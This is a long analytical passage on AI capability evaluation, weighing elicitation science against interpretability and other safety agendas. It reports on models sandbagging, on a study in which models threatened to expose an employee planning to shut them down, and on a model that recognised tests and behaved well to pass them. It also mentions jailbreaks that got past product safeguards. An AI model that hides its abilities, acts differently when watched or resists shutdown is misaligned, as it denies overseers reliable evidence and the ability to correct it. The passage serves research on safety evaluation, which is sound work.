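But it would not affect the reasoning about human employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 70% confident that severe harm requires both abilities and, independently, 60% confident that the model lacks at least one. The chance that both claims are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Perfect elicitation would have a 60% chance of confirming the inability, which would raise confidence in the whole argument to 70%, and a 40% chance of revealing both abilities, which would make the argument fail. Either result would be useful, but elicitation alone could not raise confidence above 70%, because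 that would also require a stronger case for the claim about what harm requires.

The requirement for both abilities has another weakness. The reviewers argue that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if its users supplied the missing information in a prompt, and that a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They therefore recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both. Under that stricter rule, the poor awareness results would no longer be enough, and the two stealth tasks on which Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as people would become a serious problem.

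Fine-tuning on the task, which recovered hidden abilities most dependably in the experiments, would also be harder to apply here because these awareness tests measure whether a model thinks of something without help. One worked example might teach it to look for a configuration file, and evaluators could then learn little about whether it would have done so on its own. Overstating the model's ability in this way errs on the side of caution, but it could leave a developer unable to make the inability argument for a harmless model. Evaluators would need a wider range of tasks so that they could train on some and test on others that were really different. The value of more elicitation in this case therefore depends partly on better tests.

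The reviewers doubted that testing could ever be enough for such a serious risk. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and the reviewers knew of no way to do that by testing a system from the outside. When a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Fifty attempts give the 6% mentioned earlier, and reaching one in a billion would take about three billion attempts. An inability argument can also rely on a wide safety margin, but the awareness tests did not show one, since the model succeeded on three of them at least some of the time.

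Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, arguing that AI safety cases mostly justify a release by the failure to find problems in a finished system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. On this view, better elicitation would strengthen one kind of evidence, but the main weakness of these safety cases is that they lack other kinds. The analogy is limited because engineers choose an engine's parts and know what each does. Nobody designs a language model's abilities that way, so developers have to rely more on testing.

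The follow-up to the review tested whether another organisation could reuse the case. It used the example of a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. Google DeepMind's case was of little help because RobotCorp could not accept losses above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and would get the model without Google's oversight, on which the inability claim depended. Because of that dependence, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that the case was really a control argument, which assumes that people and monitoring systems would stop a capable model. The team recommended that future versions of RobotCorp's case drop the inability part and rely on code review, physical limits on the robots and other safeguards.

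The same team thought a true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers. A developer making that case could drop the disputed comparison with human employees, but would have to show that its model was much less capable. It would therefore depend more heavily on elicitation than Google DeepMind did.

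## Staff and prestige in 2025

Six people, each working one day a week, did the most detailed outside check of Google DeepMind's inability case. Many more people work on evaluations full time, and in 2025 there were probably about as many of them as interpretability researchers. The counts are rough, though, and none of them shows how many people study elicitation.

### Counting staff by organisation

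In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed 70 technical AI safety organisations and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time researchers count as one). The active organisations had about 600 in total, twice McAleese's estimate for 2022. McAleese gave each organisation a single label, such as "evals" or "interpretability". Adding up the estimates by label gives 100 full-time equivalents at evaluation organisations and 122 at interpretability organisations.

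The evaluation total consists of 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The interpretability total covers ten groups, of which the largest are Anthropic with 40, Goodfire with 29 and Transluce with 15.

These totals are so close that classifying one organization differently could reverse their order. McAleese put all 40 people counted at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also tests its own models and does several other kinds of safety research. Without Anthropic, interpretability would have 82 people, fewer than evaluations.

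Evaluation staff at the other large developers are also missing from the 100. McAleese labelled OpenAI's 15 people "LLM safety" and Google DeepMind's 30 "misc technical AI safety research". But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists teams at both companies that assess dangerous capabilities, Preparedness at OpenAI and Frontier Safety Risk Assessment at Google DeepMind. It also lists a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Evals team at Anthropic. Leaving these teams out matters especially for elicitation because company staff can fine-tune a model before its release and outsiders often can't.

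The estimates for individual organisations are also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made a guess described in the post's comments as "intuitive". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the new edition covered more organisations and used a simpler model of their growth, which would explain some of the rise.

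None of the labels covers elicitation. Redwood Research is listed as a ten-person "AI control" organisation, but it published Joshua Clymer's analysis of when elicitation limits risk, so some elicitation research happens outside the 100. Many of the 100 write tasks, build software or run tests, and the AI Security Institute, which accounts for half of the total, also works on control.

### Counting by agenda

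Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 research agendas and let people and papers appear under more than one, which avoided the problem of single labels. For most agendas it gives a staff range, some names and the main funders. It estimates that more than 100 people work on capability evaluations, funded by "basically everyone", and that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering models, one branch of interpretability.

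Adding up the low ends of the ranges gives about 360 people for the 12 evaluation agendas and about 380 for the 14 interpretability agendas. These sums must count many people more than once, so neither is a real headcount. But the two fields again have nearly equal totals, and this time the result doesn't depend on how anyone labelled Anthropic.

Arb Research's list of research agendas has no separate entry for elicitation. The closest agenda is sandbagging evaluations, with 10 to 50 people and funding from Anthropic and the British government. Under capability evaluations, the list has 34 publications, including two duplicates. Judging by their titles, only two or three are mainly about how well elicitation works. One is *The Elicitation Game*, and another is about testing models by tampering with them.

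Arb Research also put "Science of Evals" in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas, although it found evaluations as a whole "so massive" that they needed a top-level section. It lists "underelicitation" among the published criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and "extreme underelicitation" among those of Meta, but research on fixing weak elicitation was too small or too scattered to count as an agenda.

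The graveyard entry is limited evidence. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and linked to an exception beside "Science of Evals". A reader also found three nonexistent paper titles in an unrelated section, which Arb Research corrected. Elicitation research continued, with the auditing games published in 2025 and the AI Security Institute's study of computation budgets in 2026. The entry does suggest that people surveying the field in 2025 didn't see this work as a distinct line of research with its own leaders.

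### Counting papers and trainees

Interpretability has a much larger lead in published papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19. Only nine dealt with safety evaluations, which Delaney and colleagues defined as tests for dangerous capabilities.

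This count leaves out anything a company released in another form. This omission probably affects evaluations more than interpretability, because companies report many of their test results in system cards. Delaney and colleagues also named three kinds of research that companies had little incentive to do, and that might therefore progress slowly without outside money. Evaluations were not among them.

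Company research may even be moving towards evaluation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on pre-release testing and evaluation, while paying less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Its category of testing and evaluation is probably broader than tests for dangerous capabilities, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

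Researchers counted 657 papers on interpretability and 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities at the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, a ratio of about 12 to 1. They classified the papers using a language model that was given only titles and abstracts, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Trainees have also favoured interpretability. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, is one of the main ways into the field. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of the trainees' presentations featured interpretability. By the programme's figures, 44% of that cohort's research was in interpretability and 18% was in evaluations and demonstrations of risk.

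MATS then planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of places for summer 2024. The freed places would go mainly to oversight and control, which would rise from 17% to 27%, while evaluations and demonstrations would stay almost the same at 17%. MATS based the plan on its own priorities and which mentors were available, so the shares don't simply reflect what trainees wanted. But it reported that interpretability still attracted the most interest from both mentors and applicants.

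More recent application data can't show whether this has changed. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and chose between broad tracks such as "Empirical" and "Theory". MATS says the largest track includes interpretability, evaluations, control and several other agendas.

| Source of the count | What it counts | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | 122 | 100 |
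| Arb Research, low ends added up | Staff, with double counting, 2025 | about 380 | about 360 |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 19 | 9 |
| Programme figures from MATS | Share of trainees' research, winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% (with demonstrations) |
| Automated classification | Papers at three conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 | 657 | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) |

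The gap between the staff figures and the paper figures has at least two plausible causes. Evaluators often publish reports on their own websites, where conference counts miss them. McAleese's total for interpretability includes only two academic groups, so it probably omits many university researchers who work on it. In either case, a doctoral student who reads conference papers will see far more interpretability than evaluation, and may reasonably conclude that interpretability is the better route to an academic career.

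### Whether the work has low prestige

Publication counts are only indirect evidence about prestige, and direct evidence about elicitation researchers is thin. A study of data work gives some reason to take the claim seriously. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *“Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work”* (2021), and concluded that common practice in machine learning undervalues data quality, which causes failures later. Other people's conclusions also depend on careful evaluation work, which may get little credit. But the interviews were about data in fields such as health care, so they show only that machine learning can undervalue work it relies on.

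Four common explanations for why elicitation might have low standing are that results become outdated with each new model, much of the work is engineering, findings are often confidential, and negative results are hard to publish. Some of these explanations are stronger than others.

Test scores go out of date when a company releases a new model, because the company has to run the tests again and few people will care about the old scores. Findings about methods last longer. For example, the 2024 finding that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities has held up on newer models. Outdated results are therefore a bigger problem for people who run tests than for people who study elicitation, although some elicitation results, such as the AI Security Institute's budget curves, also need regular updating.

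Interpretability has also had disappointing results, but it remains popular. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, and gave work on them lower priority. Arb Research still found 44 publications on this family of methods within a year, more than for any other interpretability agenda.

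The engineering explanation looks weaker. MATS recommends its largest track to anyone whose main tool is machine learning engineering, so engineering doesn't seem to put applicants off in general. Evaluation does need a lot of engineering. METR, for instance, built a platform for running evaluations at large scale and moved some of its infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs. Applicants may still prefer running experiments to building test environments, and the MATS figures can't separate the two kinds of work.

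Confidentiality is a better-supported explanation. Delaney and colleagues observe that companies can publish interpretability research with relatively little risk, whereas some robustness research could help attackers. Publishing elicitation research carries the same risk, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. Delaney and colleagues add that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. A researcher who wants to measure how far a company's tests understate its newest model's capabilities needs the company's cooperation and may not be free to publish the result.

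Much elicitation science can still be done in public. The experiments with password-locked models used small models and harmless skills such as coding, and any well-equipped university group could have run them. Confidentiality is a serious obstacle mainly for work on frontier models and on the most dangerous skills.

Evaluators do publish negative results. In 2024, METR reported that its work on GPT-4's agent software brought no clear gain. Apollo Research reported in the title of a research note that its early tests for scheming had "limited predictive power" for its later ones. Neither was a conference paper, while *The Elicitation Game*, which found a winning method, appeared at a leading conference. A researcher who needs conference papers to get a university job has some reason to worry about negative results, though someone at METR or Apollo Research has much less.

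METR is also the best counterexample to the claim that evaluators have low standing. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" for the organisation's success in hiring researchers, some from top doctoral programmes. *The New York Times* profiled METR in April. METR wrote the report for its donors, so it had a reason to make recruitment sound easy, but the hires and the profile are hard to reconcile with the idea that talented people avoid the field.

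However, METR is best known for its time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. A single number that rises with each new model appeals to journalists and policymakers. A study of how much higher that number would have been with better elicitation has a much smaller audience. METR's reputation therefore shows that measuring AI can bring prestige, but it is weaker evidence that studying whether the measurements are too low can do the same.

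Overall, the evidence supports a limited version of the prestige claim. Academic publishing rewards interpretability more than evaluation, and new researchers had a similar preference in 2024. But the evidence doesn't show that evaluators struggle to find recognition or recruits, and it barely distinguishes elicitation from other evaluation work.

### Doubts about scientific rigour

A field can also have low standing because other scientists doubt its methods. In July 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the AI Security Institute, criticised tests for scheming. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers found that many such studies relied on anecdotes, had no hypotheses or control conditions, and exaggerated what their results meant. They compared these studies with 1970s research that claimed, on similarly anecdotal evidence, that chimpanzees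 could use sign language.

José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, went further, telling Transformer that the science of evaluation was "non-existent", mostly because some people had ignored lessons from the past. Harry Mayne of the University of Oxford and his collaborators found problems beyond scheming evaluations. In their review of 445 evaluations from many areas of AI, papers often failed to define what they were measuring, scored it poorly and claimed more than their evidence supported.

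In one much-discussed example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, explained that whenever a model found a harmless way out, the team changed the scenario to close it off, until the harmful option looked best. Many news reports left this out. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the study as proof that researchers could easily steer models to produce headlines.

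The objection that researchers steered the models in Lynch's procedure is strong if the test is meant to show how a model tends to behave, because misbehaviour in a scenario that was adjusted until it occurred is little evidence of behaviour in ordinary use. The objection is much weaker if the test is meant to show what a model *can* do. Good elicitation then requires repeated adjustment, because a single success proves the ability.

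Control conditions matter for both. Taylor and colleagues could tell that prompting was misleading only because their auditing games included honest models. The main elicitation experiments have fairly good controls, since the researchers compared their results with ordinary models or with a known ceiling.

Elicitation research is more exposed to a different criticism, which Arb Research records. Tests for sandbagging may show models playing along with a contrived scenario instead of hiding their abilities for reasons of their own. Better controls alone wouldn't resolve this criticism, which resembles the worry that planted failures may differ from natural ones.

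Several researchers told Transformer that the criticism didn't apply to all scheming studies. Ryan Greenblatt felt his team's work was getting "lumped in" with the rest, and the AI Security Institute had credited one of his papers with a strong control condition. But Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, agreed that machine learning researchers needed more training in experimental design. He and Orallo said behavioural and cognitive scientists usually get more of it.

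The AI Security Institute already has cognitive and social scientists working with computer scientists, and they write down their hypotheses before designing experiments. Mindermann expected the field to keep needing quicker, less rigorous studies too, because models change so fast. If the shortage is partly of experimental skill, evaluation organisations could recruit more people from psychology and the social sciences, few of whom would otherwise have worked on interpretability.

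## Interpretability and other agendas as rival uses of the same effort, 2025–2026

Most people who could do elicitation research are machine learning researchers who could equally study models' internal workings, methods of oversight or alignment training. An evaluation team that hires a psychologist, however, takes nobody away from interpretability. Elicitation supports inability arguments, which hold only while a model is too weak to cause the harm in question. The other agendas have one clear advantage because they aim at arguments that would still hold for a model that could cause that harm. So the best use of one more researcher depends on how likely each agenda is to produce such an argument, and how soon.

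### The case for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked more researchers to take up interpretability. He argued that developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand how their models produce any behaviour. He thought behavioural tests were especially weak against deception, and compared them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

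Amodei's long-term aim was a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. A developer would scan a model, train it to correct what the scan found, and scan it again. He expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4.

The scan would also show a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, and Amodei hoped that interpretability could reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has. A developer with such a tool would no longer have to find the right prompt, so interpretability could in principle replace part of elicitation, though probably not all of it. A model may know a lot of virology and still be unable to plan an experiment, and a scan of the model alone would not show what it could do with better agent software or a hundred times the budget.

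Interpretability research had been blocked for a while because most artificial neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. Amodei reported that Anthropic's researchers had used sparse autoencoders to separate out more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found at most about 3%. The researchers had also begun to trace how concepts combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which then helps to activate "Austin".

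In a more practical experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help an investigation, but not that the teams needed them.

The timetable is the weak point of Amodei's case. He would "bet strongly" on reliable scans within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, years before Amodei was confident it would succeed. He concluded that the field needed more people quickly. One could also conclude that developers will need some other safety argument in the meantime.

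### Doubts from inside the field

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks, in a personal capacity, with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, but he no longer did. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Barring a major breakthrough, he expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to reach that level for AI far more capable than people.

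The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda found this argument compelling but incomplete, and thought it held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. The best interpretability tools still make substantial errors in describing a model's activity, even when the model isn't hiding anything.

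A safety argument based on interpretability would also require researchers to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, and they could always have missed one. Barnett and Thiergart made much the same objection to capability tests, so a developer who switches from elicitation to interpretability does not escape it. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they covered.

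By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that this was partly because the team was disappointed with progress, including its own. The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they mostly didn't.

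The team now picks problems on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", even though the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the new approach, arguing that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. This is a good reason for somebody to keep working on the ambitious version of interpretability. But it would justify almost any basic research, so it does little to help a new researcher choose between interpretability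 and elicitation.

Nanda still wanted interpretability among a developer's safeguards, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. In the earlier example with invented numbers, elicitation missed 80 of the 200 dangerous models among 1,000. Suppose the developer also uses a probe for signs of underperformance, which catches 40% of those 80 models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Of the models that pass both checks, 48 have the capability and 720 don't, so the risk after two negative results is 48/768, or about 6%, compared with 9% after elicitation alone.

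Without the probe, elicitation would have to catch about 73% of capable models instead of 60% to do as well. So even a mediocre probe could help as much as a large improvement in elicitation, provided that the two miss different capable models. But the probe's false alarms would also lead the developer to investigate 80 harmless models. False alarms were a serious problem in the auditing games, where they led the auditors to ignore their probes.

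### Oversight and alignment training

Debate and nested oversight are two methods of scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. In nested oversight, people supervise a weak system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. If these methods worked, a developer could keep correcting a model more capable than its supervisors. The developer might eventually trust such a model's advice on whether the next one is safe, which is the basis of a deference argument.

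Developers are using AI to oversee AI before it has been proven to work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that frontier companies increasingly do this internally, including in safety evaluations, which may make it hard for staff to check the oversight itself. Their report is the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that more than 100 scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May 2026.

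The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommended that researchers estimate the probability that each of the most promising methods for controlling advanced AI would succeed. It cited a group at MIT that had outlined how to do this for nested oversight. Such work measures how far people can trust oversight, just as elicitation science measures how far they can trust capability tests.

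Better oversight could also improve elicitation. With reliable AI assistance, the people who rate a model's answers during training might recognise a deliberately mediocre answer in a field they know little about.

Alignment training has far more staff than the other agendas. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour step by step through training, mostly in the companies' own teams, with funding from most of the industry. According to Arb Research, this approach assumes, among other things, that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practised it.

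Training may well make a model safe, but developers also need evidence that it did to argue that the model is trustworthy. The model's refusals are not enough. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products, so the developer of a model with a dangerous ability has to assume that some users will get past its refusals. Bengio and colleagues also think developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, including fine-tuning and monitoring. In those cases, too few companies were willing to apply the methods properly, and adding alignment researchers would not change that.

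### What one more researcher might add

| Agenda | Safety argument it could support | Could the argument hold for a model capable of harm? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation science | Inability | No | Someone may find a better method, and a model acting alone may use strategies nobody thought of |
| Interpretability | Trustworthiness | Yes | Researchers can't show that they have found every dangerous mechanism |
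| Scalable oversight | Trustworthiness or deference | Yes | Someone has to verify the AI systems that do the checking |
| Alignment training | Trustworthiness | Yes, with evidence that the training worked | The model may behave well only because it recognises the tests |

Of the four agendas, only elicitation supports an argument that developers have already used widely. It also has the fewest people working on it, as far as anyone can tell.

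In a simple model, progress in a field grows with the logarithm of its staff, so each doubling brings the same improvement. If *V* is the value of progress in the field and *n* is the number of people in it, one more person adds about *V*/*n*. The midpoints of Arb Research's ranges are 30 people for sandbagging evaluations and 150 for reverse-engineering. With those figures, the next researcher does more good in elicitation unless progress in reverse-engineering is worth at least five times as much. For alignment training, with 500 people, the factor is about 17.

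Someone who favours interpretability could accept that factor of five, because a working brain scan would remain useful for models far too capable for any inability argument. If it were worth twenty times as much as reliable elicitation but only a quarter as likely to arrive in time, an extra person would be equally valuable in either field. The formula also overstates what an extra person would achieve in elicitation if the field is small because outsiders can't get the access they need.

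Elicitation has another advantage that these numbers don't measure. An AI control researcher who commented on Nanda's post pointed out that a company may need to convince other people that its model is dangerous, and doubted that anything except behaviour would do it. An official can watch a recording of a model breaking into a server, but would have to trust a probe before accepting its reading as evidence.

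### Evaluation awareness, where the agendas meet

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make tests of tendencies unreliable, because a model may behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. It can also make capability tests unreliable, if the model holds back because it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic ran into the problem in 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them, not because the training had solved alignment.

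A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. The team measured how the model's activity differed between two contrasting prompts and used that difference as a direction representing awareness of being tested. When it subtracted this direction during the tests, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

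The true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activity may cause bad behaviour unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of research.

The tests also measured the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. In a capability test, an evaluator could use the same method on a model suspected of holding back to see whether its score rises. This would be a more targeted version of adding random noise to the weights, which sometimes revealed sandbagging in earlier experiments. But steering that damages a model's abilities would lower the score and could hide the capability the evaluator was looking for. Evaluators would therefore need to try steering first on models with known hidden abilities,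 as they did with noise.

The study partly answers an older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which claims that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Google DeepMind agrees that fine-tuning or better test data is often enough, but thinks evaluators will find it very hard to keep writing scenarios realistic enough to fool capable models. It also thinks steering has strengths where better data is weak.

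The critique is stronger against the field's elaborate methods. Researchers worked for years on sparse autoencoders, partly to isolate concepts more cleanly, but the simple steering direction worked at least as well. Nanda (2025) used this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers should judge their methods by results on concrete tasks. He also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he is "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective.

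Interpretability and elicitation mostly don't compete in this area. Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers were the best people for the Sonnet 4.5 project because they know how to work with a model's internals, although the result did little to explain the model. The team also suggests using elicitation to measure progress in interpretability, by testing whether a new technique extracts harmful knowledge from a model with good refusal training. Someone who moved from reverse-engineering to this kind of work would still appear under "interpretability" in most staff counts. A funder who wanted more elicitation research could get some of it by paying interpretability researchers to change projects.

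The Sonnet 4.5 study, part of an audit before release, gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a reassuring test result, but not a reason to call the model safe. That is useful, but it falls well short of the scan on which Amodei hoped to base release decisions. In 2026, researchers used a model's attention heads to recover part of a hidden ability, which also helps more with finding a problem than with ruling one out. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that established evaluation methods, including those that modify a model's internal activity, could not give high-confidence assurances about the model's worst-case risks.

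Meanwhile, evaluation awareness had become a practical obstacle for outside testers. According to the same document, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often stated that it was being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Testers without access to a model's internals can't use steering. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing clues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it. Nanda proposes editing the model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have already ruled out being in a test. This requires less access than steering, but it depends on the model doing its important reasoning in writing.

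### Objections to favouring elicitation

One objection is that companies will do elicitation work anyway. They make money from models that perform well, so they already spend heavily on training, tools and agent software to improve performance. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's own post-training improved GPT-4's performance far more than METR's further work did. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up under 5% of employees at each of five large developers. If the rest are looking for ways to improve performance, a few elicitation researchers may seem unnecessary.

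Commercial teams work on the tasks that customers pay for. A company has strong reason to find out how well its model can fix software, but much less reason to find out how well it could help someone culture a pathogen, a task its products should refuse. A product team also stops when the model is good enough to sell or when further gains cost too much. It doesn't need to know how much better someone else could make the model perform, so its work does not produce an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

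The critiques that Arb Research collected support this reply, since they accuse companies of under-eliciting their models in safety tests, and these are the same companies that spend so much on performance. The objection is stronger for hacking than for biology. Ordinary programming skills carry over to finding software flaws, so commercial work probably brings out much of a model's hacking ability.

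A second worry is that better elicitation makes AI more capable. Companies have built products around the written reasoning that chain-of-thought prompting first brought out. A safety team that discovered a similarly powerful technique would be giving every developer a way to improve its models.

That is a real drawback, but the rival agendas share it. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, training on human instructions and preferences, a form of alignment training, had a larger effect on its target skill than any prompting method. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and encouraged competitors to invest in it for the same reason. Elicitation science may also be less risky than elicitation itself. Evaluators can use a study of how often fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability to judge how far to trust a low score, and such a study doesn't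 necessarily make the model more useful to customers.

The third objection concerns secrecy. Song and colleagues noted that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". They thought rival companies and countries would all gain from exchanging information about some other work on dangerous capabilities. For instance, a company that discovers a new risk of criminal misuse would want others to guard against it.

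The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omits the warning and describes improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities as an area of shared global interest. The change may only reflect editing. The original concern, which Shevlane and colleagues had already raised in 2023, is still reasonable.

Secrecy also makes each researcher's work less useful, because a method that a company keeps to itself improves only that company's tests. Companies could recover some of the lost benefit by sharing methods with each other privately.

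### What experts list as priorities

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus show broadly what experts want researchers to work on. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the April 2025 conference that led to the first edition, among them staff of the main AI companies, government institutes, universities and several evaluation organisations.

Both editions state that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. Both call for more reliable ways to elicit such capabilities, and for methods of inferring that a model has a rare or suppressed ability that testers can't easily bring out in a laboratory. The 2025 edition adds an economic reason for better measurement in general: it would let developers work with smaller safety margins.

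The 2026 edition goes further and recommends that evaluation reports describe how the testers elicited the model's performance, because results may depend heavily on the setup. It says that work to improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months", whereas Amodei forecast that reliable interpretability would take years.

For policymakers, Bengio and colleagues also sort the most urgent research into seven areas of policy. Four of the seven call for better tests of what models could do to cause harm:

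- In cybersecurity, they want harder tests of offensive skills.
- For biological and chemical weapons, they want studies of how much a model would help an attacker.
- For models with public weights, they want developers to retrain a model for harm before release and see how dangerous it becomes, which is elicitation by fine-tuning.
- For loss of control, they want tests that work even when a model recognises them and understates its abilities.

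None of the seven lists mentions interpretability by name, although the main report includes it among the ways to verify that a system works as intended. Scalable oversight does appear, as research on whether AI systems that supervise other AI are trustworthy.

The document doesn't rank its priorities, and including one didn't require dropping another, so this doesn't show a preference for elicitation over interpretability. Some of the people involved also had established views on the subject. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, had argued in 2024 that behavioural tests give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and the edition makes the same point. Mary Phuong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the scheming inability case, also contributed. Still, the company employees who took part had no obvious reason to agree that their own tests were inadequate, and the document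 they contributed to plainly states that they are.

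## Capability thresholds crossed, and how long inability arguments last, 2025–2026

Developers had already begun to admit that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, treating it as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did.

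By late 2026, frontier safety cases relied mainly on inability arguments for some capability thresholds but not for others. Much of the case for elicitation science assumes that most safety cases rely on them, which was a fair description in 2024.

In the table, "crossed" means the developer concluded that the model had the capability. "Not ruled out" means the developer applied stronger safeguards because its tests could not exclude the capability. A developer can make an inability argument only for a model it judged had not reached the threshold.

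| Threshold | System and date | Developer's finding | Main support for the safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Anthropic's threshold for help to people with basic training | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
| Biology: OpenAI's High | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
| Biology: Anthropic's CB-2 (novel weapons) | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026, and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not reached | Inability |
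| Hacking: OpenAI's High | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
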